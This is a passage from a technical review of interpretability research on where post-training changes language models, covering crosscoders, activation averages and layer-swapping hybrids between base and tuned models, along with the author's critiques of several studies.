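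These average differences revealed what the models had trained on, even though the text was unrelated to their training. The researchers used a technique called Patchscope, inserting the averages into a prompt that led the model to name the closest words. For a model trained on false claims about baking, the top word was "Culinary". When the researchers added the average difference to the fine-tuned model as it answered unrelated questions, it also wrote text resembling its training data.

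They then gave the activation results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of the training. With up to five questions to the models, the agent identified at least the general topic in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results did so in only 39% of cases, even with 50 questions.

The researchers suspect overfitting. All the examples in a narrow dataset share a topic, so a model can reduce its loss by representing that topic all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the average difference with the original model's value. The fine-tuned models got worse at predicting their training data, and two of the three tested got better at predicting ordinary text. Mixing in one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded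 the grade for identifying the general topic. In some models, the extra data also made the false facts harder to learn.

With the same method, the researchers found little or no trace of chat training, which covers many topics and tasks. They therefore warn against using narrowly fine-tuned models as stand-ins for chat models. A constant topic signal on the first few words of any web page is much easier to find than a refusal feature that is active only on certain requests.

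This warning applies to Delta-Crosscoder because Kassem and colleagues tested it on the same kinds of model. The simpler averaging method did about as well as Delta-Crosscoder on most of them, and better on the model that preferred cats. Delta-Crosscoder may also work well on chat training, but we can't tell from this test.

### Preference tuning on its own

Most of the comparisons between base and chat models measure the combined effect of SFT and preference tuning. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, isolated preference tuning by starting from three chat models with 3–4 billion parameters and applying six preference-tuning methods, including PPO and DPO. They trained a crosscoder on each pair of models from before and after tuning.

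All six methods kept most of the original features. PPO also largely preserved their directions, while DPO rotated many of the shared ones. The researchers detected this rotation, which the norm test would miss, by measuring the angle between each feature's two directions. After DPO, a simple classifier was also worse at telling preferred from rejected responses in two of the three models.

The PPO result is the closest of these to classic RLHF, but it may partly reflect how little the training did. On MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability, the three models' average scores moved from 4.84 to 4.94, from 6.33 to 6.23 and from 7.35 to 7.37. DPO changed the scores by similarly small amounts, so the scores alone don't explain why DPO rotated more features. The training also used LoRA only on the attention matrices, and its preference data came from AI feedback instead of human ratings. Larger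 updates to the whole network could add more features.

A crosscoder can also cover more than two models. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* uses a crosscoder trained on the base, SFT and reinforcement learning versions of each model, Qwen3-4B and Qwen2.5-7B, and finds that SFT adds many more features than reinforcement learning. Because both versions share a dictionary, the difference between their feature counts is more useful than either count alone. Shrinkage and decoupling could still exaggerate this difference, since they can make more features look new in a model that has moved further from the base.

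### Which layers the searches cover

Nearly all this evidence comes from the middle of the network:

| Search | Models compared | Layer |
|---|---|---|
| Minder and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 13 of 26 |
| Jacob and Santiago | Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 13 of 26 |
| Jiralerspong and Bricken | chat models from different developers | middle |
| Kassem and colleagues | models before and after narrow fine-tuning | one middle layer |
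| Sinha and colleagues | chat models before and after preference tuning | the layer where a classifier best detected preferences, averaged with its two neighbours |

Minder and colleagues studied the midpoint of Gemma 2 2B because they expected the richest representations there. Their results count against the strict claim that post-training leaves middle-layer features untouched. A small number of features are specific to the chat model, and some of them influence refusals. The base and chat models share the great majority of features, but many of those have changed direction.

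None of these searches compares a middle layer with a late one in the same base and chat models, so they can't show whether post-training adds more features near the output, as the late-layer view implies. Layer 22 of Gemma, for example, might have ten times as many chat-only features as layer 13, or it might have fewer than layer 13.

Training a second crosscoder at layer 22 would be a start, but comparing the number of new features at each layer could mislead, because the residual stream may carry features added by layer 13 forward to layer 22. Suppose chat training adds 100 features by layer 13 and 30 more by layer 22. The later crosscoder could find all 130, making the late layers look more heavily changed even though 100 of those features began earlier. The two crosscoders would also need similar dictionary sizes, sparsity and reconstruction quality, since these can affect how many features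 appear to be new.

A crosscoder that covers several layers at once could avoid the double counting. *fmxcoders* (2026) describes dictionaries that span eight layers of a single model, including layers 9–16 of Gemma 2 2B. Extending one to the last layer and to both the base and chat models would give each feature a separate direction at every layer in each model. Researchers could then find the first layer where a feature appears in the chat model but not in the base model.

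## Swapping layers between base and post-trained models

Similarity scores and crosscoders find differences between two models, including some that don't affect their output. For example, if post-training changes a middle-layer direction that no later layer uses, CKA similarity may fall while the output stays the same. To test which differences matter, researchers copy internal states from one model into the other and check whether the second model's output becomes more like the first's.

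This technique is activation patching, and *Weight Patching* (2026) distinguishes two forms of it. In the standard form, researchers run one model on a clean input and a corrupted one, and copy activations between the two runs. In the cross-model form, they run two models on the same input and copy activations from one model into the other. The input and the remaining weights stay fixed, so any change in the output must come from the copied activations.

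Copying the chat model's entire residual stream after layer 16 into a 32-layer base model, at every token position, creates a hybrid with the chat model's first 16 layers and the base model's last 16. The halves fit together without an adapter because both models started from the same weights. The opposite hybrid, with base layers below and chat layers above, directly tests whether the chat model's late layers can produce its behavior without its earlier layers.

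### The four-way swap

Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, ran both hybrids alongside the two original models. Zhou split each model at about 60% of its depth, so the early part includes most of the middle layers. The base and tuned models start from the same prompt and write their most likely token at each step until they disagree. Let $t^+$ be the tuned model's token at that point and $t^-$ the base model's. For a state $U$ entering the late layers and a set of late layers $L$, the tuned token's lead is

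$$Y(U, L) = \text{score}(t^+) - \text{score}(t^-).$$

Replacing the base late layers with the tuned ones changes this lead by

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

when the early state comes from the base model, and by

$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

when it comes from the tuned model. The interaction is the difference, $C = \Delta_{\text{tuned}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. If it is near zero, the late changes work equally well on either state. If it is positive, they work better after the tuned model's own early layers.

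Zhou measured this interaction in five released pairs of base and chat models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, on 600 prompts covering conversation, formatting and safety. The comparison covers all of each model's post-training, not RLHF alone. On average, the tuned late layers increased the tuned token's logit lead over the base token by 0.759 when run on the base model's state and by 2.439 when run on the tuned model's state. The difference, 1.680, is the interaction. About 31% of the late layers' effect therefore remains without the earlier changes. They multiply the odds of the tuned token over the base token by 2.1 on the base state, compared with 11.5 on the tuned state. The interaction was positive in every pair, ranging from 1.253 in Llama 3.1 8B to 2.534 in Mistral 7B.

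The 31% is a share of the late layers' effect, not of everything post-training did. An example shows the difference. The last column below contains Zhou's averages, rounded, and the other columns contain invented leads that match them:

| | Base late layers | Tuned late layers | Added by tuned late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base early state | −1.50 | −0.74 | 0.76 |
| Tuned early state | −0.40 | 2.04 | 2.44 |

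Post-training raises the lead by 3.54 in total. Changing only the late layers raises it by 0.76, and changing only the early layers raises it by 1.10. The remaining 1.68 appears only when both are changed. Each set of changes adds 1.68 more when the other is present, so the two depend on each other equally.

Zhou also counted how often the late layers changed the model's top-ranked token. On the base state, swapping in the tuned late layers moved the tuned model's token to first place in 22.3% of cases. On the tuned state, the swap left the top-ranked token unchanged in about 47% of cases. The complete tuned model always ranks its own token first at these positions, so the base late layers must also have ranked it first in those cases. Changes to the early layers were therefore enough by themselves to produce the tuned model's token about twice as often as changes to the late layers. The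 comparison slightly favours the early part because it has more layers, and all four combinations used the tuned model's readout. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that post-training leaves the middle of the network unchanged.

### Seven models from one base

The effects of changes to the late layers don't always depend on changes to the early ones. OpenMath2 is a version of Llama 3.1 8B that went through SFT on mathematics. On mathematics problems, its late layers raised the lead of its preferred token by 3.430 when given the base model's state and by 3.275 when given OpenMath2's own. The interaction between early and late changes, −0.154, is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This large effect is the best evidence that tuned late layers can work without tuned early ones. But the test measures one token at a time, so it doesn't show that a base model with the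 tuned late layers could produce a whole solution. Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers may already supply useful candidates for mathematics, so the late layers only have to choose between them.

Zhou compared OpenMath2 with six other models built on Llama 3.1 8B, using 1,400 prompts on a range of subjects:

| Model | Interaction |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu 3 after SFT | 0.458 |
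| R1-Distill | 1.391 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 1.570 |
| Hermes 3 | 1.646 |
| Tulu 3 after DPO | 1.732 |
| Tulu 3, final | 2.202 |

Further training does not always create an interaction. Zhou continued pretraining the base model on either code or biomedical text, which made it better at predicting that kind of text. On the same 1,400 prompts, the interaction was −0.002 for the code model and 0.018 for the biomedical model. The biomedical model's interaction rose to 0.283 on biomedical prompts, so the interaction can be specific to what the model learned.

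The Tulu rows provide rare evidence of how the interaction changes by training stage. It was 0.458 after SFT, 1.732 after DPO and 2.202 after the final stage, RLVR. Zhou warns against crediting each increase to the stage where it appears, so these results don't establish that preference tuning makes late layers depend on early ones.

That caution is justified partly because Zhou compared each checkpoint with the base model at the point where those two first disagreed, so the three tests often concern different tokens. The interaction is also measured in raw score units, so it would grow if later training simply made all the scores more extreme. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found such an effect in six families of models, where the gap between the scores of two possible answers varied far more from text to text after post-training. Comparing the ratio $\Delta_{\text{base}}/\Delta_{\text{tuned}}$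 across stages would remove much of this problem. Finally, a large interaction doesn't require preference tuning, since R1-Distill learned by SFT on a stronger model's reasoning and its interaction is three times that of Tulu's SFT checkpoint.

### Familiar and invented cues

Released models differ in too many ways to show what produces the interaction, so Zhou trained pairs of models that differed only in how the prompt specified the answer's format. Each model learned to answer short problems in four formats: plain text, JSON, XML and a reversed answer. In each pair, one model received the format request in ordinary language, and the other received an invented code for it, such as "DAX". The problems, target responses and number of training steps were identical.

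Both models learned the task almost perfectly, following the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. But the model with invented codes relied more on its own early layers in all six pairs:

| Base model | Interaction, ordinary request | Interaction, invented code | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.92 | 6.49 | 5.56 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.86 | −0.68 | 4.18 |

(Each figure averages three training runs.) The result makes sense because a base model has already learned what "answer in JSON" means, so the tuned late layers can use its early state. It has learned no meaning for "DAX", which the tuned model's early layers seem largely to supply.

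The negative figures for Llama mean that the late changes usually worked better on the base model's state than on the tuned model's. Perhaps the tuned early layers had already pushed the score so far towards the target that the late layers could add little. The size of the difference for Qwen also depends on how it is measured. When Zhou counted only the target token's score, without subtracting a rival token's, the difference fell from 5.56 to 2.15, with a confidence interval that barely excluded zero. The difference for Llama hardly changed.

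This experiment, which used SFT with LoRA, shows that two models can give the same responses while dividing the computation differently between early and late layers. RLHF often changes how a model responds to requests it already understands, which resembles the ordinary-language condition more than the invented-code condition. If the result depends on whether the model already understands the request, RLHF could leave late layers fairly independent of early ones, but no one has tried the experiment with preference rewards.

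### How far to trust a hybrid

A hybrid's late layers receive states that they never met in training, so its output could reflect disruption instead of what each part learned. Zhou ran several checks for this and related problems:

- **Rotation.** Aligning the two models' activations with the best rotation barely changed the interaction (1.615, against 1.609 without it).
- **Choice of boundary.** The interaction was positive wherever Zhou split the models: 1.80 at half depth, 1.42 at 70% and 0.34 when only the last layer counted as late.
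- **Readout.** With the base model's readout instead of the tuned one, the average was 1.704.
- **Choice of token.** At randomly chosen later disagreements, the interaction was 56% as large. The first disagreement therefore exaggerates the typical effect but does not create it.
- **Longer text.** When Zhou scored fixed continuations of eight further tokens, the interaction was still positive, at 2.71.

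The choice of token also affects the final answer. On grade-school mathematics problems, Zhou forced Meta's Instruct model to write either its own token or the base model's at the first point where the two differed substantively, then let it continue. It solved 74.9% of problems with its own token and 71.7% with the base model's.

One alternative explanation remains. Suppose mixing two models makes the hybrids indecisive, so that both mixed leads are close to zero. The interaction then reduces to

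$$C \approx Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) + Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}}).$$

The first term is positive and the second negative. If the tuned model is more confident in its token than the base model is in its own, with leads of, say, 3.0 and −1.3, the sum is 1.7. That is almost exactly the average Zhou found, and it would arise without any real interaction between layers. OpenMath2 counts against this explanation, because its late layers worked well on a hidden state from another model. Comparing the four leads separately for each chat model would settle whether the explanation is correct.

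Laubrock's hybrids sometimes behaved unlike either of the models they combined. Laubrock asked models whether German texts came from a person or an AI and measured the answers with $d'$, which is 0 at chance, positive when a model's scores tend to rank the texts correctly and negative when they tend to rank them backwards. On textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus, an open Swiss model, had a $d'$ of 0.43, and its SFT version had a $d'$ of −0.04. A hybrid that took its first eight layers from the SFT version had a $d'$ of −0.50, and one that took only its first layer from the SFT version had a $d'$ of 0.73.

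When hybrids of the same models judged whether factual statements were true, they scored within or close to the range of the two original models, both of which were well above chance. Joining layers therefore doesn't disturb models in general, but it may do so when the original models are nearly guessing, because a small change can then reorder the answers.

A patch that fails to change the output as expected is also hard to interpret. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, used patches within single models to study how Olmo 3 adds numbers. Probes could decode the carried digits from the activations, but swapping those activations between problems did not reliably change the answer in the expected way. The information may be spread over more layers and positions than the patch covered.

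### A skill that SFT repairs in the middle layers

Laubrock's clearest result concerns negation. Asked whether a statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true, the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B did badly, and SFT repaired them. Each model has 32 layers, so hybrids can show which of them the repair needs. On 300 pairs of statements, for which the highest possible $d'$ is 4.15, the results were:

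| Lower layers | Upper layers | OLMo 2 | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| all base | all base | 0.63 | −0.87 |
| first 8 from base | 24 from SFT | 3.76 | 4.15 |
| first 16 from base | 16 from SFT | 0.38 | −0.94 |
| all SFT | all SFT | 3.20 | 4.15 |

The whole improvement disappeared when only the upper half of the layers came from the SFT model. The necessary changes were in layers 9 to 16, the second quarter of the model. In Apertus, the first 12 SFT layers were also sufficient, even with base layers above them. This is strong evidence that the late layers don't act alone on this task.

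Laubrock then copied only the states at the statement's tokens. In OLMo 2, inserting these states from the SFT model at layer 12 gave the base model 82% of the improvement. SFT had changed how the model represents a negated statement, and the base model's upper layers could already use the new representation. In Apertus, the same patch gave at most 23%, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement, where the model prepares its answer.

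A truth probe trained on simple affirmative statements generalizes differently to negated ones after SFT, which matters to anyone reusing a probe. In the base models, this probe ranked negated statements backwards, with a $d'$ of −1.28 in OLMo 2 and −1.43 in Apertus. The corresponding probes in the SFT models ranked them correctly, at 0.69 and 3.05. The base models already contained the information needed to judge negated statements, since a probe trained on those statements could separate true from false perfectly in both versions of each model.

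Preference tuning seems to have added little here. On the full set of statements, OLMo 2's $d'$ rose from 0.80 to 3.36 with SFT and was 3.10 in the final model, after DPO and RLVR.

### A reported peak at layer 8

Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, makes a much more specific claim: that preference tuning works through a narrow band of middle layers. Chaudhury compared Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, with its Instruct version on 80 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. For a prompt $x$ with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the measure is

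$$\Delta \log p = \log p(y^+ \mid x) - \log p(y^- \mid x).$$

Chaudhury copied one layer's states at a time from the Instruct model into the base model and measured how much this margin rose. The largest gains came from the middle layers. Mixing in a larger share of the Instruct states increased the gain, while substituting random noise or a model's own states had almost no effect. Chaudhury then used LASSO, a regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 had a nonzero coefficient (−0.18).

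The sign of that coefficient means that the gain was smaller on prompts where the two models differed more at layer 8, the opposite of what one would expect if that difference produced the gain. LASSO is also a poor way to single out a layer, because distances at neighbouring layers usually rise and fall together, and LASSO tends to keep one of several correlated predictors and drop the rest.

The training stage is unclear too. The paper's patching figure labels the Instruct model "DPO", but its methods section describes supervised fine-tuning. Either way, comparing a base model with its Instruct version can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. Even without these problems, 80 pairs on a single small model would be weak evidence for a general claim.

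The gain from patching in Chaudhury's experiment fell away in the late layers, which is puzzling because it should have stayed high. Copying the whole residual stream after the last layer leaves only the base model's readout in place, so the hybrid should behave almost exactly like the Instruct model. Laubrock checked both ends of the network in other models, and the hybrid's $d'$ was within 0.05 of the expected parent's in 15 of 16 cases.

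The patch may have replaced the state at only one position, such as the end of the prompt. In that case, a late-layer patch could affect little beyond the next token, and an early-layer patch would do little because the two models barely differ in the early layers. A middle-layer patch could still influence later tokens through attention. The curve would then peak in the middle regardless of which layers training had changed.

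Copying states the other way, from the base model into the Instruct model, changed little. Chaudhury sees this as a sign that alignment information flows in one direction. If the patch did replace the whole stream, the result would instead mean that the Instruct model's upper layers kept its preferences even on a base state, as the late-layer view predicts. That would conflict with the results of Sharma and Trivedi (2026). In *Representational Inertia*, they found in many pairs of models that tuned late layers fall back towards base behaviour when they receive base states, at depths that vary by model.

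The effect is also suspiciously large. In a test at layer 9, the average gain was about 160, which would multiply the odds of the preferred response by roughly $10^{69}$. In some runs, Chaudhury inserted states recorded while the Instruct model processed the preferred response. Those states contain the response itself, so inserting them could make it more likely regardless of tuning. Other studies give better reasons to think that middle layers matter, and this one adds little.

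### Layers that change and components that matter

Li and colleagues studied SFT on translation, question answering and sentiment, without joining models together. They measured where SFT changed a network and, separately, which parts of the tuned network the task depended on. They trained every weight of four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers, much as in OLMo 2.

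To find the important parts, they treated each model as a graph in which every attention head and MLP sends its output to later components. Edge attribution patching estimates how much the task score would change if one connection carried the signal from a corrupted input, such as a review with its most emotional word masked. For a connection from component $u$ to component $v$, the estimate is

$$S_{u \to v} = \Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_{a_v}\mathcal{L} \cdot \Delta a_v\big]\Big|,$$

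where $\mathcal{L}$ is the task score, $a_v$ is the input to $v$, and $\Delta a_v$ is the change in that input when $u$ receives the corrupted text. Multiplying the gradient by the change avoids having to patch every connection separately.

The 400 highest-scoring connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were often not the layers that had changed most. Actual patching supported the ranking, since corrupting those 400 connections cut performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random ones. The damage from the random ones shows that the task also depends on much of the rest of the network.

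This mismatch is less of a problem for the late-layer view than it first appears, because a component can be essential without having changed. Suppose a middle layer detects sentiment in both the base and tuned models, and SFT only teaches the last layer to write "positive" or "negative". The middle layer would receive a high score because the task depends on it, but the last layer would show the largest change and account for the whole improvement. In mathematics, for example, Nepal and colleagues found the same layers important before and after post-training.

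In a second, more relevant experiment, Li and colleagues froze the components that two tasks shared, then trained the model on one of the tasks. In all nine combinations they tried, the model did better on the other task than it did after ordinary training. So ordinary SFT does alter important components, and this affects performance, even if most of the visible change is near the output.

### Can late layers act alone?

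For SFT, whether the tuned late layers work without the changes to earlier layers depends on what the model learns. OpenMath2's late layers worked fully without them, while the repair of negation failed completely without changes in the lower half of the network. Across released chat models, Zhou found that the late layers kept about a third of their effect without the earlier changes. Li and colleagues never ran tuned late layers on a base model's state, so their attribution scores don't test this, and Chaudhury's patching results are too ambiguous to settle it.

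Some changes in style begin at earlier tokens in the prompt, even though the late-layer view should hold best for style. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, fine-tuned three chat models on narrow tasks and exchanged the stored attention states of earlier tokens between the original and tuned versions. Given the tuned model's stored states, the original model answered in German, although it had not been trained to do so by default. Skills such as extracting data into JSON mostly did not transfer this way. Because the stored states come from every layer, the experiment can separate the effects of different token positions but not of different layers. It does show that a model's style can change even when the weights generating the answer are unaltered.

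Layer swaps between models trained with reinforcement learning suggest that the middle layers matter most. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) exchanged blocks of layers between two versions of a 64-layer model that had been trained with reinforcement learning on code and differed in their rate of timeouts. Layers 16 to 47 accounted for nearly the whole difference, layers 24 to 31 alone for about half, and the layers at either end for almost none. Li and colleagues found that merged vision-language models kept the gains from reinforcement learning when they kept both the middle and late layers of the model trained with it, but this doesn't show that the late layers alone would have been enough.

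Swaps between successive training stages are still rare. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) compared models after DPO with the same models after a final stage of reinforcement learning, which in Tulu 3 was RLVR. Susceptibility to cues in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, rose in 19 of 20 combinations of model and cue. Swapping part of the computation between the two checkpoints could raise or lower this susceptibility, so the method works even across a single stage of training. Running Zhou's four combinations on a model just before and just after RLHF would directly test how much its late layers can do alone.
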